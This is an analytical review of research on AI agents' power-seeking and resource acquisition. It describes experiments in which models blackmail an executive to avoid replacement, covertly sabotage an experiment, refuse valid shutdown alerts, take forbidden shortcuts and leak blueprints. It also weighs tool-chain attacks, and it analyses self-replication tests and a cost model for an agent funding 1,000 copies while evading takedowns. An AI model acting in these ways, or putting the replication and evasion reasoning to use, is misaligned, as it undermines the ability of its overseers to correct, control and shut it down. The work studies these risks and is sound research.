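*STAC* (2025) tested how agents handle sequences of tool calls that combine to cause harm. Every call but the last was harmless on its own, and the attacks succeeded 91.2% of the time on average. The researchers were deliberately trying to misuse the agents and had checked beforehand that each sequence worked in the test environment. The figure therefore measures how vulnerable agents are to such attacks, not how often they would combine tools harmfully by themselves.

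Tests that judge each tool call separately can't detect harm that comes from combining allowed calls. *Mind the GAP* (2026) counted forbidden tool calls by six models under neutral instructions. In runs where a model called at least one tool, it avoided all forbidden calls only 11% to 24% of the time, depending on the model. Even these figures leave out harmful combinations of allowed calls. For example, an agent might be allowed to look up both a list of patients and a medication database, but combine the results into information that it should not reveal.

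The same limitation applies to software that approves tool calls one at a time. *Local Allow, Global Deny* (2026) tested a scheduling agent in two versions of the same situation. The approval software allowed the same three steps in both, but the agent offered a different time slot in each. Checks on individual steps can't show whether the difference came from a harmless tie-break, a malicious choice or a planted instruction.

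Testing every combination quickly becomes impractical. The 143 tools in Takashita's inventory form about 10,000 pairs and 477,000 groups of three, even ignoring the order in which the agent uses them. *CompoSkill* (2026) mentions an earlier study that covered 211,000 pairs of agent skills, but not chains of three or more.

Agents can also exceed their authorisation when nobody is attacking them. *Authorization Drift in LLM Agents* (2026) measured how often agents went beyond the data, tools, task or time that a user had authorised. The most common problem was collecting too much data early on. Expanding the task or continuing for too long formed a separate group of problems that appeared later. Each model's rate was stable across runs, with a standard deviation below 0.02.

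Collecting more data than it needs can increase the number of actions an agent can take. For example, if the agent reads an unnecessary file and finds a password there, it may be able to do things it couldn't do before.

In 720 test episodes across eight privacy-sensitive areas, *OverAct* (2026) compared the tools agents called with the smallest set each task required. Limiting agents to the required tools substantially reduced access beyond that set without lowering the share of tasks they completed, so they didn't need the extra access. According to the study, users may not always object to such access, and it may not always cause harm.

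Whether a step is acceptable can also depend on when the agent takes it. *DEPUTYBENCH* (2026), a test of agents in business settings, treats reading a protected record as premature if the agent hasn't yet checked the condition for reading it, though the same call could be acceptable after the check.

### Reachable effects and reliable agents

An agent may not be able to do everything in the closure, because it has to find the right chain of actions and carry out each step correctly. If each step succeeds independently with probability p, a chain of k steps succeeds with probability pᵏ.

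| Success rate per step | 5 steps | 20 steps | 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 59% | 12% | 0.003% |
| 99% | 95% | 82% | 37% |
| 99.9% | 99.5% | 98% | 90% |

An agent that gets nine steps in ten right would almost never complete a chain of 100 steps. The agent also has to know the chain exists. If it can't find out about the nightly program, it can't plan to use the program, although it could still cause a payment by accident.

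Zhu and Cai distinguish between how many actions are available to a system and how well it chooses among them. They also describe tests in which agents sometimes completed a task but were much less likely to complete it on every attempt.

However, a long chain can still be easy for the agent. The formula should count only the steps that the agent has to get right, and the spreadsheet example has just one. The payment program and the supplier carry out the other steps as part of their normal work.

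Agents can also recover from mistakes. If an agent with a 90% success rate per step can notice each failure and try that step once more, the rate rises to 99%, and its chance of completing 20 steps rises from 12% to 82%. If it instead attempted the whole chain ten times without retrying individual steps, it would have about a 73% chance of succeeding at least once. This assumes that the attempts are independent and that nobody stops the agent after a failure.

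The success rate also changes as models improve. Zhu and Cai cite research showing a rapid increase in the length of software and research tasks that AI systems can complete half the time. They note that a 50% success rate is too low for many practical uses. But it may be enough for an agent that can keep trying, so auditors who dismiss a chain as too difficult may need to reassess it when the firm switches to a better model.

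A chain of tool calls that fails partway can still do damage, because the agent has already carried out the earlier steps and some of them may be hard to undo. *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting* (Kasneci and Kasneci, 2026) points out that when an AI system has tools, a small misunderstanding can lead it to change data or permissions instead of just producing a wrong answer.

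## Experiments that offer AI models ways to gain power

An agent that can gain money or access through a series of actions may still not be inclined to try. To measure inclination, researchers put language models in simulated workplaces where they can take an action that would gain them power, and count how often they take it. MACHIAVELLI, a 2023 benchmark built from text-based games, was an early test of whether models would use unethical tactics to reach their goals. Later experiments give models email accounts, command lines and other tools.

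In Carlsmith's comparison, seeking power becomes more attractive as a system's best ordinary option gets worse. The highest rates of power-seeking come mostly from experiments that made that option very bad.

### Blackmail to avoid replacement

In the best-known experiment, *Agentic misalignment* (June 2025), Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, tested 16 models from several companies. Each played "Alex", an agent that could read all of a fictional company's email and send messages without approval. The emails it read showed that an executive planned to replace Alex with another AI system that day and was having an affair. Alex could try to stop the replacement by threatening to reveal the affair, although nobody had told it to.

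Anthropic varied Alex's motive. In one version, the instructions gave Alex the goal of serving American interests, and the company in the scenario then adopted a more global outlook. In another, Alex had no stated goal and its replacement would have the same priorities, so the only apparent motive was the threat of replacement.

| Model | Blackmail rate with goal conflict and threat | Blackmail rate with threat only |
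|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 96% | 86% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 95% | 78% |
| GPT-4.1 | 80% | About 0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 79% | 66% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 65% | 1% |
| GPT-4o | 15% | About 0% |

No model blackmailed anyone when there was neither a goal conflict nor a threat, so access to the emails wasn't enough by itself. But the experiment varied Alex's reason to seek power while giving Alex the same email account in every version, so it can't show how the rate of blackmail would change if Alex had more or fewer options.

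In a second scenario, a rival company asked Alex for confidential military blueprints. When Alex had a goal conflict but faced no threat, models leaked the blueprints in 4% to 100% of runs. Anthropic made clear that the leak wouldn't increase Alex's influence at the company, so the result is better evidence of disloyalty than of power-seeking.

Anthropic deliberately left Alex no harmless way to prevent its replacement. The emails implied that colleagues had already failed to change the executive's mind, that the chief executive and the board were out of reach, and that anyone who might succeed the executive agreed with him. Alex could still accept being replaced, but any misbehaviour was likely to take the form of blackmail, which was easy to count and compare. When Anthropic added instructions not to use personal affairs as leverage, Claude Opus 4's blackmail rate fell from 96% to 37%.

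### A safe tool that always fails

*PropensityBench* (Sehwag, Shabihi et al., 2025) gave 12 models a safe tool and a forbidden one and told them that either would complete the task. It also named the forbidden tool in the instructions and described the harm it would do. The 5,874 tasks covered cybersecurity, biology, chemistry and "self-proliferation", which includes a model acquiring resources and copying itself.

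The safe tool was nominally available, but it returned an error every time, so a model could complete the task only by doing what the instructions forbade.

Before facing any pressure, models used the forbidden tool in 18.6% of tasks on average. Sehwag and colleagues then sent up to 12 increasingly urgent messages about matters such as deadlines, shortages of computing power or the model's possible replacement. The average rose to 46.9%, with individual models ranging from 10.5% for OpenAI's o3 to 79.0% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

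Some of this rise may reflect more opportunities to fail, because the full test allowed up to 156 turns, while the stage before any pressure allowed 12. A model with an independent 1% chance of using the forbidden tool on each turn would use it at least once in 11% of 12-turn runs and 79% of 156-turn runs. But the messages probably mattered too, because more than 90% of GPT-4o's forbidden calls came immediately after one.

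Renaming the forbidden tool also had a large effect. When the tool was given a harmless-sounding name, o4-mini's rate of using it rose from 15.8% to 59.3%, even though the tool's function and the warnings about it stayed the same. So how often a model uses an option depends partly on how the option is presented.

Only 35 of the 979 underlying scenarios concern acquiring resources, so the overall averages are weak evidence about that behavior. Across all the self-proliferation tasks, the rates under pressure ranged from 8.8% for o3 to 90.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

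### The forced-choice criticism

In *Lessons from a Chimp*, Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025) compare research on AI "scheming", the covert pursuit of goals that people don't want, with attempts in the 1970s to teach language to apes. They argue that the ape researchers attributed too many human traits to the animals, relied too heavily on anecdotes and lacked a strong theory, and that AI researchers should avoid the same mistakes.

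This criticism is fairly strong when applied to forced choices. If every harmless option fails, a high rate of harmful actions may show only that the model keeps trying to finish its assignment. It doesn't show what the model would do with an ordinary range of options. Anthropic reports that models generally preferred ethical options when they had them, and acknowledges that real deployments usually offer more alternatives. It also suggests that putting the affair and the replacement so close together may have made blackmail an unusually obvious option.

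A related problem arises when researchers revise a scenario until a model misbehaves. Suppose they try 50 versions, run each one 50 times, and the model's true rate of misbehaviour is 2% in all of them. The chance that at least one version will show a rate of 8% or more is about 59%. If the researchers then remove a threat from that version and run it again, the rate will probably fall, even if the threat had no effect. Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues (2026), in *Propensity Inference*, call this circular analysis.

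Anthropic revised its prompts to make two Claude models misbehave more often. A drop from 96% to zero over 100 runs is too large to be chance, but a prompt tuned with the threat in place might stop producing misbehavior when any important part of it changes. This explanation is less likely because models from other companies also misbehaved at high rates, and Anthropic hadn't tuned the prompts on those models.

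The setup doesn't determine whether a model resorts to blackmail. GPT-4o faced the same choice as Claude Opus 4 and usually didn't blackmail anyone. Official routes also fail in real workplaces, so it is useful to know which models break the rules when that happens. I think these reasons justify using forced-choice tests to find failures, but not to estimate how often models seek power.

Järviniemi and colleagues, who work at the UK AI Security Institute, as Summerfield and colleagues do, tried to address the criticism with better controls. They built 11 scenarios in which a model could misbehave, for example by suppressing a message that recommended the company stop using the model. They varied 12 features of each scenario independently and collected 628,653 samples from 23 models. When revising the scenarios, they used randomly chosen combinations of features to avoid favouring the combination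 they expected to produce the most misbehaviour.

Giving the model a goal, or creating a conflict between its goal and people's, had some of the largest effects. Whether the unsanctioned action would work had only a small effect. This is some evidence against the classic argument's assumption that a model weighs the consequences of each option. However, Järviniemi and colleagues caution that their cues about whether an action would work were often subtle, and that they don't know what the models believed.

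### Blocking and opening routes

Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko (2026), in *Instrumental Choices*, came closest to varying the options while keeping the model and its task fixed. They wanted a test that was more realistic than earlier tests and used less prompting. One earlier test they list is InstrumentalEval, which Yufei He and colleagues built in 2025 to test whether reinforcement learning makes models more likely to pursue instrumental goals. They describe it as narrow and as a mixed test of what models can do and what they choose to do.

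Their own benchmark has seven tasks on a simulated computer, several of which involve scarce resources. In one task, a team is about to run out of cloud-computing credits. The agent can scale back services and request an extension, or it can take credits from another team without the finance department's approval. In a different task, the agent can submit a job under a higher-priority account that isn't its own. The researchers ran each task in eight versions with ten models. They scored the runs mainly by what had changed on the computer, without relying on the models' stated reasoning.

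| Version | Runs in which models took the shortcut |
|---|---|
| Policy forbids the shortcut; official route works | 1.9% |
| Same, but success is critical | 1.9% |
| Same, but the policy is vague | 6.7% |
| Policy permits the shortcut | 8.1% |
| Policy permits the shortcut, but it doesn't help | 0.5% |
| Policy forbids the shortcut; official route is blocked | 17.6% |

Blocking the official route left the models with fewer effective actions, but they took the shortcut about nine times as often. In Carlsmith's terms, the block lowered the value of the best ordinary option. Turner and colleagues' theorems fit this result, because having more ways to answer can make acquiring power less likely to be optimal. Removing actions can therefore increase power-seeking if the removed actions were the harmless ones.

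When the shortcut was useless, the models took it in only about one run in 200, even though it was still available and the policy still allowed it, so they weren't just trying every tool they could find. This seems to conflict with Järviniemi and colleagues' finding that whether an action would work had only a small effect. The results may differ because models respond more to whether an action helps with their assigned work than to whether it would protect them from replacement.

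In a small follow-up with two Gemini models, the researchers reran the blocked version with and without an approved way to report the obstacle. The models took the shortcut in 13 of 18 runs without this option and 4 of 18 with it. But a reminder of the policy had the same effect, so the reporting option may have worked partly by reminding the models of the policy.

The averages depend heavily on which models and tasks the researchers chose. The two Gemini models took 57 of the 86 shortcuts in the main experiment, and 73 of the 86 occurred in just three of the seven tasks. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 each took no shortcuts in 168 runs, which is consistent with a true rate of up to about 1.8%. When the official route to more credits was blocked, GLM-5.1 transferred another team's credits, while GPT-5.5 reported the shortfall and left the task unfinished.

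### Taking more power than a task needs

Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues found evidence in 83 of the 86 cases that the model took the shortcut to finish its task. In 74 of those, it had tried the official route first. The classic argument also predicts that a system will gather more resources than it currently needs because they could be useful later.

In *SysAdmin*, Azarm, Wei and Nambiar (2026) tested directly for power-seeking. They made seven models administrators of a simulated Linux computer, with very broad control over it, and gave each model ten tasks. Each task could be completed in a harmless way. For example, a model might have to create an account that could only read certain records. If it also gave itself permanent, password-free control of the machine, that counted as power-seeking.

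A language model acting as judge flagged power-seeking in 51 of 2,800 completed tasks, and human reviewers agreed with 40 of these flags, or 1.4% of all tasks. After this review, the rates ranged from zero for Grok 4 Fast to 5.6% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. To check that the judge could recognise power-seeking, Azarm and colleagues told Gemini 2.5 Pro to acquire extra privileges and resist termination, and the judge flagged all 40 of those runs.

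Threatening the models with termination if they failed too many tasks didn't raise the average. Before correction, the average was 1.0% with the threat alone and 2.0% without it. This differs sharply from the blackmail results, but the models in SysAdmin could respond to the threat by doing more of their assigned work. Claude Opus 4.6 openly did this, going back to repair earlier tasks when its pass rate fell below the threshold.

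Even the small overall rate may be too high. Gemini 2.5 Pro often started later tasks from a list it could see, guessing each task's instructions from its name, and Azarm and colleagues attribute some of the model's flagged behaviour to such mistakes.

In another respect, the rate may be too low. Azarm and colleagues define power-seeking to include evading oversight, but they counted refusals to stop work separately. When they sent a security alert with a valid code telling the model to abandon its task, Claude Opus 4.6 refused 60% to 70% of the time and GPT-5.2 about 40%. Counting these refusals as power-seeking would raise the rate considerably. However, the models said they doubted the alert was genuine, so the refusals could reflect either resistance to oversight or excessive suspicion.

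Whether a model needs power to complete a task or merely gains it along the way also depends on the model's ability. A harmless route may be enough for a skilled administrator but not for a model that can't get it to work. Power-seeking occurred in 8.7% of tasks that took 16 to 20 turns, compared with 1.0% of those that took five or fewer.

SysAdmin is good evidence that wide access alone doesn't make these models grab power on short, ordinary tasks, but weaker evidence about longer assignments. A model with ten tasks of at most 25 turns each has little time to benefit from extra resources, so even one that cared only about completing its tasks might have no reason to collect them.

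### Broad permissions and several ways to respond

*Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) studied newer models with broader permissions and more than two ways to respond. In one scenario, the model is the main research agent on a project at an AI company and can edit code, run experiments and message colleagues. Records show that it had objected to an experiment that would remove some of a model's internal representations, and that the project lead overruled it and restricted where it could post.

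The agent can let the experiment go ahead, refuse to help, openly interfere or secretly sabotage it. Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered in 19 of 20 runs, and did so covertly in 11 of those 19. In one run, it found that the training program would load a stored file without checking it, and replaced the file's contents with zeros. The experiment then appeared to succeed but had no effect. Nobody had listed this as something the agent could do, so it was only in the effective action space.

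Of the other 11 models, only Kimi K2.6 acted covertly, making an unauthorised backup in one run. Open interference was much more common, with Claude Opus 4.6 interfering in 13 of 20 runs. The agents gained control over a decision, not money or computing power. The range of responses also makes it harder to attribute the sabotage to a forced choice. But Lynch and colleagues searched for scenarios that would produce failures, partly by testing them on Gemini 3.1 Pro, so that model's rate of sabotage can't be used to estimate how common sabotage would be elsewhere. They also didn't compare agents with broad and narrow permissions.

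In 12 of the 20 runs, Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote that it might be in a test. In the original blackmail experiment, Anthropic asked Claude Opus 4 to decide whether the situation was real. The model used blackmail in 55.1% of the runs where it wrote that the situation was real and in 6.5% of the runs where it wrote that the situation was a test.

Low rates of misbehaviour in newer models are hard to interpret. Anthropic withheld Claude Haiku 4.5's full results on scenarios including blackmail because the model often said that it was being tested, so Anthropic didn't trust the results to represent its behaviour in real situations (quoted in Willison, 2025). Claude Sonnet 4.5 reached a blackmail rate near zero after training on similar scenarios. But *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) reports that it still misbehaved more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in situations unlike the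 ones it had trained on.

### The same request with and without tools

Some experiments give a model the same harmful request both in chat and when it acts as an agent with tools. *Behavior Beyond Text* (2026) tested five models with 2,304 prompts and found that a model's refusal rate in chat poorly predicted how safely it used tools. In the worst case, the gap between chat refusals and safe tool use equaled 66% of the requests the model had refused in chat.

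A model can also refuse a request in its text while carrying it out through tool calls. *Mind the GAP* describes a model that replied to a pharmaceutical request by saying it had to follow data-protection rules, while calling tools to retrieve and export the protected data. *Before Retrieval Begins* (2026) reproduced this mismatch in open-weight models.

One explanation is that safety training in chat doesn't fully carry over to tool use. *Behavior Beyond Text* found that the internal signal behind refusals was weaker in four of the five models when they were choosing actions. But restoring the signal reversed only a minority of the unsafe tool calls in four of the five models, so something else about tool use must matter too.

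Training experiments also give mixed results. Nearly all of Anthropic's harmlessness training environments for Claude 4 were chats without tools. Kutasov and colleagues found that adding tool descriptions to these environments substantially reduced misbehaviour in agent scenarios, even though the tools were useless for the requests. However, training on a small set of tool-free conversations in which the model advised people on ethical dilemmas also greatly reduced misbehaviour. In *Before Retrieval Begins*, training on written refusals sometimes prevented harmful tool calls, but it made two other models stop using tools for harmless requests as well.

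These comparisons vary the actions available to the model more directly than the blackmail tests do. They show that a model can be less cautious when it acts than when it talks, but because the harmful goal comes from the user, they don't show that tools give the model a reason to seek power for itself.

### An experiment that changes only the options

None of these experiments changes only the number of options for acquiring resources, and such an experiment is hard to design. If researchers remove every such option, the model can't acquire resources, whatever its tendencies. Adding tools also lengthens the prompt and may draw the model's attention to what the tools are for.

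A better design would give the same model the same task and ten extra tools in every run. All ten tools would be harmless in the first condition, one would let the model acquire resources in the second, and five would in the third. The tool descriptions would be equally long and equally neutral. Researchers would also vary whether extra resources helped with the task and whether the official route worked, and would test every combination of these with the three sets of tools.

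In every condition, the agent could also ask a simulated manager for more access. A request through an approved channel isn't misbehaviour, but such requests would help distinguish a model that has no use for resources from one that can't get them. If the model asked for computing power when it had no tool for acquiring it, and took it without permission when it did, the narrow action space had removed only the model's ability to take computing power.

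The results could distinguish between several explanations:

- If models take resources by accident, the rate should rise with the number of acquiring tools even when the resources are useless.
- If they compare gains and costs, five equally good tools should add little to one, but a cheaper or safer tool should matter.
- If they mainly want to finish the task, they should take resources when the official route fails and leave them alone when it works.

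Another condition could restrict the model to text replies and have a simulated employee carry out its instructions exactly. The model would then have almost the same options as it does with tools, so any difference in behaviour would come mainly from the form of the output. Replacing this employee with one who questions suspicious requests would show how much a human reader limits the model's options.

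The experiment would need many runs because the behaviour is rare. Researchers would need about 1,140 runs per condition to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in its rate from 2% to 4%, compared with the 210 runs per version in *Instrumental Choices*. The 12 main conditions would take roughly 13,700 runs for each model, about half as many as Järviniemi and colleagues collected per model on average. Testing whether models stockpile resources for later would take longer, because each run would have to last until the resources could become useful.

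## Tests of what an AI system can acquire through the internet

In the simulated workplaces, an agent could get another team's cloud credits with a few commands. On the real internet, it has to get money and computers from people and companies, who usually want something in return and can refuse. Researchers have mostly tested this ability one step at a time.

### The steps involved

Suppose the bookkeeping firm's agent set out to keep itself running without the firm. It would have to do five things.

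| Step | What it can do online by itself | What it needs from people |
|---|---|---|
| Earn or receive money | Sell writing, code or other digital work; trade; ask for donations | Customers or donors; physical work if it sells goods |
| Pass identity checks | Fill in the forms | A legal identity, which only a person or an organisation has |
| Rent computing power | Order and pay for a server | A provider willing to take its money |
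| Keep its accounts | Pay bills and answer routine messages | A legal identity again, if the provider repeats its checks |
| Grow faster than its costs | Start copies of itself on other rented machines | More customers, and more accounts that pass the same checks |

The agent doesn't need a body for most of this, and it could pay people to do physical work. A legal identity is harder to replace. *Self-Sovereign Agent* (Qu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) examines AI systems that could pay for their own operation without anyone's help. The paper acknowledges that agents would struggle to use ordinary banks because they aren't natural persons. An agent could instead hold cryptocurrency, which in practice belongs to whoever has the key, and some companies already accept it as payment for access to AI models and cloud servers. So an agent without a legal identity has fewer customers and suppliers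 to choose from, but it still has some.

A person could also lend the agent an identity, knowingly or because the agent had misled them. The agent would then depend on someone who could withdraw their help or report the agent, much as the chat assistant depends on its readers.

Qu and colleagues sort agents into four levels of independence. At the first level, a sponsor pays for everything and can stop the agent by ending the program. At the second, the agent covers its own costs but still runs on a particular machine or account, so closing that account stops it however much money it has. At the third, the agent can start copies of itself elsewhere, and at the fourth, it can also change its methods when a platform or market changes.

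*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) defines self-replication as deploying a complete working replica on other machines, including the model's weights (the numbers that training produces). An agent that runs on a company's private model would have to steal the weights to do this. It could instead start a second agent that sends requests to the same company, but the company could then cut off both. An agent that runs on an open-weight model doesn't need to steal the weights, because anyone can download them.

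### Tests of self-replication

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) built RepliBench (2025), a set of 20 evaluations of the skills an AI system would need to copy itself across the internet. The tasks include passing the identity checks that financial services require and buying computing power from a cloud provider. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) tracks results on 11 of the 20 evaluations. The best model from early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time on these, while two models succeeded more than 60% of the time by summer 2025.

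The five best models in the third quarter of 2025 were better at obtaining money and computing power than at copying themselves onto new machines and keeping access to them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* shows a similar pattern in two older models, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and GPT-4o, which did well at obtaining computing power but were less consistent at other tasks.

The table above might lead us to expect the opposite, since the early steps are the ones that need a legal identity. The likely explanation is that the tests are easier than the real actions. AISI describes them as simplified, and a simplified identity check may leave out the fraud team that would keep watching the account afterwards. AISI thinks current models are unlikely to succeed under real conditions, where they would have to complete all the steps in order without anyone noticing. An agent with an independent 60%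 chance of passing each of four stages would complete all four only about 13% of the time.

AISI had seen no model spontaneously try to replicate itself. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published in February, concluded that current systems couldn't combine the necessary skills over long periods in the real world.

Other tests begin with machines already within the agent's reach. In one scenario from *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, an agent has to balance the load on a computing service. In another, an automatic process keeps scaling down deployed services to free up resources, which puts the agent at risk of termination. Both scenarios can show whether an agent would copy itself onto the machines it can reach, but they reveal little about how it would pay for more.

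An agent that broke into other people's computers wouldn't have to earn money, prove its identity or rent servers. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026) considers the possibility that somebody might release such an agent deliberately, or that an agent might break in on its own initiative. The paper warns that people with few resources may soon be able to release one. It also predicts that self-replicating agents will become much harder to contain once they can run on cheap, widely available hardware.

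This route depends heavily on hacking skill, which has improved quickly since the RepliBench results. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports a February 2026 estimate that the length of cyber tasks that models could complete had been doubling every 4.7 months since late 2024. Two later models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, substantially exceeded that trend. A RepliBench score from summer 2025 is therefore probably a poor guide to what models can do at the end of 2026.

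Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, rated the quality of 19 studies of models released up to mid-2025. Two of the studies concerned autonomous replication, and their results conflicted. Uuk and colleagues classed the evidence as "Speculative", their lowest rating. The ratings describe the quality of the evidence, not the likelihood of the danger. None of the 19 studies scored highly on whether its results would carry over to real deployments.

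AI developers' own reports now offer limited evidence about what their systems could acquire online. Past versions of OpenAI's and Anthropic's safety frameworks listed autonomous replication as a capability to track. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, published in September, instead assesses autonomy mainly by how much the model could speed up AI research, and its table of contents lists no test of self-replication. Anthropic judged that Mythos 5.1 remained well below its human researchers and engineers. This finding doesn't settle whether the model could support itself, because a system could be a mediocre researcher and still earn enough to pay for a server.

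In the system card, Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1 was among the most capable models it had tested at completing covert side tasks without getting caught. Anthropic treats this as weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor.

### METR's threat model

METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI systems, uses the term *rogue replication* for AI systems that can acquire and maintain the resources they need to operate independently of people, and can evade attempts to shut them down. METR considers this one of two main precursors to an AI takeover. The other is AI that speeds up AI research more than tenfold.

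In November 2025, METR assessed whether OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, or models that OpenAI might develop in the following six months, could be capable of rogue replication. It gave the model 170 tasks, mostly in software and AI research, rather than asking it to earn money or rent servers. From the results, METR estimated the model's *50% time horizon*, the length of task that it completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a human expert. The estimate was 2 hours and 42 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 75 minutes to 5 hours and 50 minutes. METR then projected an upper bound of about 13 and a half hours by April 2026. It expected most reasonable projections to stay below 20 hours, which it still considered too low for rogue replication.

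METR also argued that agents do worse in practice than on benchmarks. Earlier agents could solve many hour-long coding problems but made catastrophic errors when stocking a vending machine or organising a simple party. An agent that had to hide from police and fraud investigators would need to be far more reliable. METR concluded that rogue replication looked very unlikely over those six months.

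The period covered by that forecast has since ended. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* cites a METR estimate that the length of tasks agents can complete doubles roughly every four months. At that rate, a horizon of 2 hours and 42 minutes would grow to about 21 and a half hours in a year, just beyond the range that METR had found reassuring. We therefore can't rely on the 2025 assessment to rule out self-replication by current agents. They may still be unable to replicate themselves, since METR never said that a 20-hour horizon would be enough.

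For its next assessment, the *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, METR examined whether AI agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without anyone's knowledge or permission. The companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models. METR found that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small rogue deployment, but not the means to make it highly robust. It expected that agents would be able to make such deployments substantially more robust within months.

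Companies could leave this exercise silently and withhold information, so METR may not have seen everything relevant. But the different answer makes sense, because an agent inside an AI company is already close to computing power that somebody else pays for, and perhaps to model weights. It doesn't need to find customers or open a bank account. For such an agent, access to the company's own systems may matter more than access to the internet.

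### Tests of earning money

An agent outside an AI company has to cover its own costs, and Vending-Bench offers one of several kinds of evidence about whether a model could. It measures simulated profit as the model runs an imaginary vending-machine business, ordering stock and setting prices over a long period. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, published in June, reports that Fable 5 did best on Vending-Bench at its "high" effort setting, not at the maximum. The test can show whether a model sticks to a sensible plan. But no real customer pays, so a high balance isn't evidence that the model could earn the same amount outside the simulation.

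In Anthropic's Project Vend, a Claude model ran a small shop with real money in the company's San Francisco office for about a month in 2025. It chose the stock and set the prices while people restocked the shelves, and it lost money. A second phase with newer models and improved tools went better. Even a profit would be limited evidence that the model could operate independently, because Anthropic supplied the premises, the legal identity and most of the customers.

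Qu and colleagues mention an agent that wrote and published more than 2,000 blog posts and earned about $200 in a week. They don't report what the agent cost to run, and that week may not have been typical. They also cite several studies of agents that trade shares or cryptocurrency. Someone who reports a profitable trading run may have tried others that lost money, so trading results need a longer record than most.

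The Remote Labor Index (2025) tests whether agents can complete freelance projects from start to finish, including 3D modelling and architectural design. Qu and colleagues quote results in which leading agents succeeded on only about 2.5% of projects. The index measures the quality of the work, but profit also depends on other things. If a project pays $400, an agent that succeeds one time in 40 earns an average of $10 per attempt, so it makes a profit only if an attempt costs less than that. It would also have to find clients willing to accept 39 failures for every success. At a 25% success rate, it would earn an average of $100 per attempt.

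The 2.5% figure is more than a year old, and newer models would presumably do better. Qu and colleagues argue that self-funding agents are a near-term possibility, but accept that there is little evidence of agents supporting themselves over long periods. They attribute this partly to early mistakes that build up over a long job, and partly to the lack of a benchmark that measures revenue and running costs together.

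### A budget for 1,000 copies

According to Qu and colleagues, an agent's expected revenue must cover the cost of running the model, using tools, renting servers, paying transaction fees and repeating failed attempts for the agent to fund itself.

At the cheap end, Qu and colleagues report that the AI system MiniMax M2.5 can cost about $1 an hour to run in certain configurations, so a copy running continuously would cost about $730 a month. At the expensive end, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) lists a price of $8 per million tokens the model reads and $40 per million it writes. An agent that read a million tokens and wrote 50,000 every hour would spend $10 an hour, or $7,300 a month. These token counts are assumptions, and a real agent might use several times more or fewer.

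The blogging agent's $200 would cover a week of the cheap model, which costs $168, and leave $32 (19% of that cost) for any other expenses. A week of the expensive model would cost $1,680.

Now suppose an agent spends its whole profit on new copies, each copy earns as much as the first, and starting a copy takes one month's running costs in advance. Let m be the monthly profit as a share of running costs, and let d be the share of copies that providers shut down each month. The number of copies is then multiplied each month by

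(1 + m)(1 − d)

and the time needed to get from one copy to 1,000 is

ln(1,000) / ln[(1 + m)(1 − d)] months

if the multiplier is above 1.

| Margin over cost | No closures | 10% closed each month | 20% closed each month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 10 months | 12 months | 15 months |
| 50% | 17 months | 23 months | 38 months |
| 20% | 38 months | 90 months | Shrinks |
| 5% | 142 months | Shrinks | Shrinks |
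| 1% | 694 months | Shrinks | Shrinks |
| 0% | Never grows | Shrinks | Shrinks |

A highly profitable agent would reach 1,000 copies in under a year, and moderate closure rates would barely slow it. An agent with a 20% profit margin would need more than three years, or seven and a half if it lost a tenth of its copies every month. When the margin is close to zero, growth takes decades even if nobody interferes. The number of copies falls if providers close more than m/(1 + m) of them each month, where m is the profit margin. That threshold is one in six at a 20% margin and one in two at 100%.

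Qu and colleagues describe the same idea as a race in which new copies have to start faster than people take them down. An agent that can't afford new copies will lose the race however slow the takedowns are, so it must also meet the condition on costs.

The formula overstates how easily the agent could grow. It allows fractions of a copy, but a single real copy with a 20% margin would have to save for five months before it could start a second. With a 10% chance of closure each month, it would survive that long only 59% of the time. If starting each new copy cost as much as running one for two months, the 20% case without closures would take about six years instead of three.

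The formula also assumes that closures are spread evenly. If all the copies used one wallet, one cloud provider or one company's model, a single decision could stop them all. An agent could avoid this by spreading its copies across suppliers, but it would then have to pass more identity checks and maintain more accounts.

Finally, demand for the agent's work has to grow with the number of copies. At $730 each, 1,000 copies cost $730,000 a month. If customers spent only $50,000 a month on the kind of work the agent did, that would cover the cost of at most 68 copies. The rest would have to find other work or run at a loss.

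### Whether internet access is enough

People have built large fortunes online, and an agent would have some advantages over them. It could work all the time without a salary, and if one copy found a profitable line of work, the others could take it up at once. To double the size of its business, it would need only another server, where a person would have to hire and train staff. It also might not have to grow gradually, since a single trade, donation or theft worth $730,000 would pay for 1,000 cheap copies for a month.

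However, the founders of successful online businesses generally had bank accounts, registered companies and employees, and could sue anyone who didn't pay them. They are also a minority, since most online businesses fail.

Competition is probably the strongest reason to doubt rapid growth. The table's first row requires an agent to earn twice what it costs to run every month. If anyone can rent the same model for $1 an hour, other people will take up work that pays well and push prices down towards cost. Legitimate businesses can also offer contracts and refunds. An independent agent might keep a higher margin if it had a better model than its competitors, ignored taxes or did work that lawful businesses refuse, although the last two would give the authorities a reason to look for it.

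Growth also makes an agent easier to detect, because a thousand copies that open similar accounts and sell similar work leave a pattern that a single copy doesn't. Computing power is limited too. Even someone who argues that AI agents could survive on the open internet might expect the world to keep them from getting most advanced chips, and to get better at keeping them out over time.

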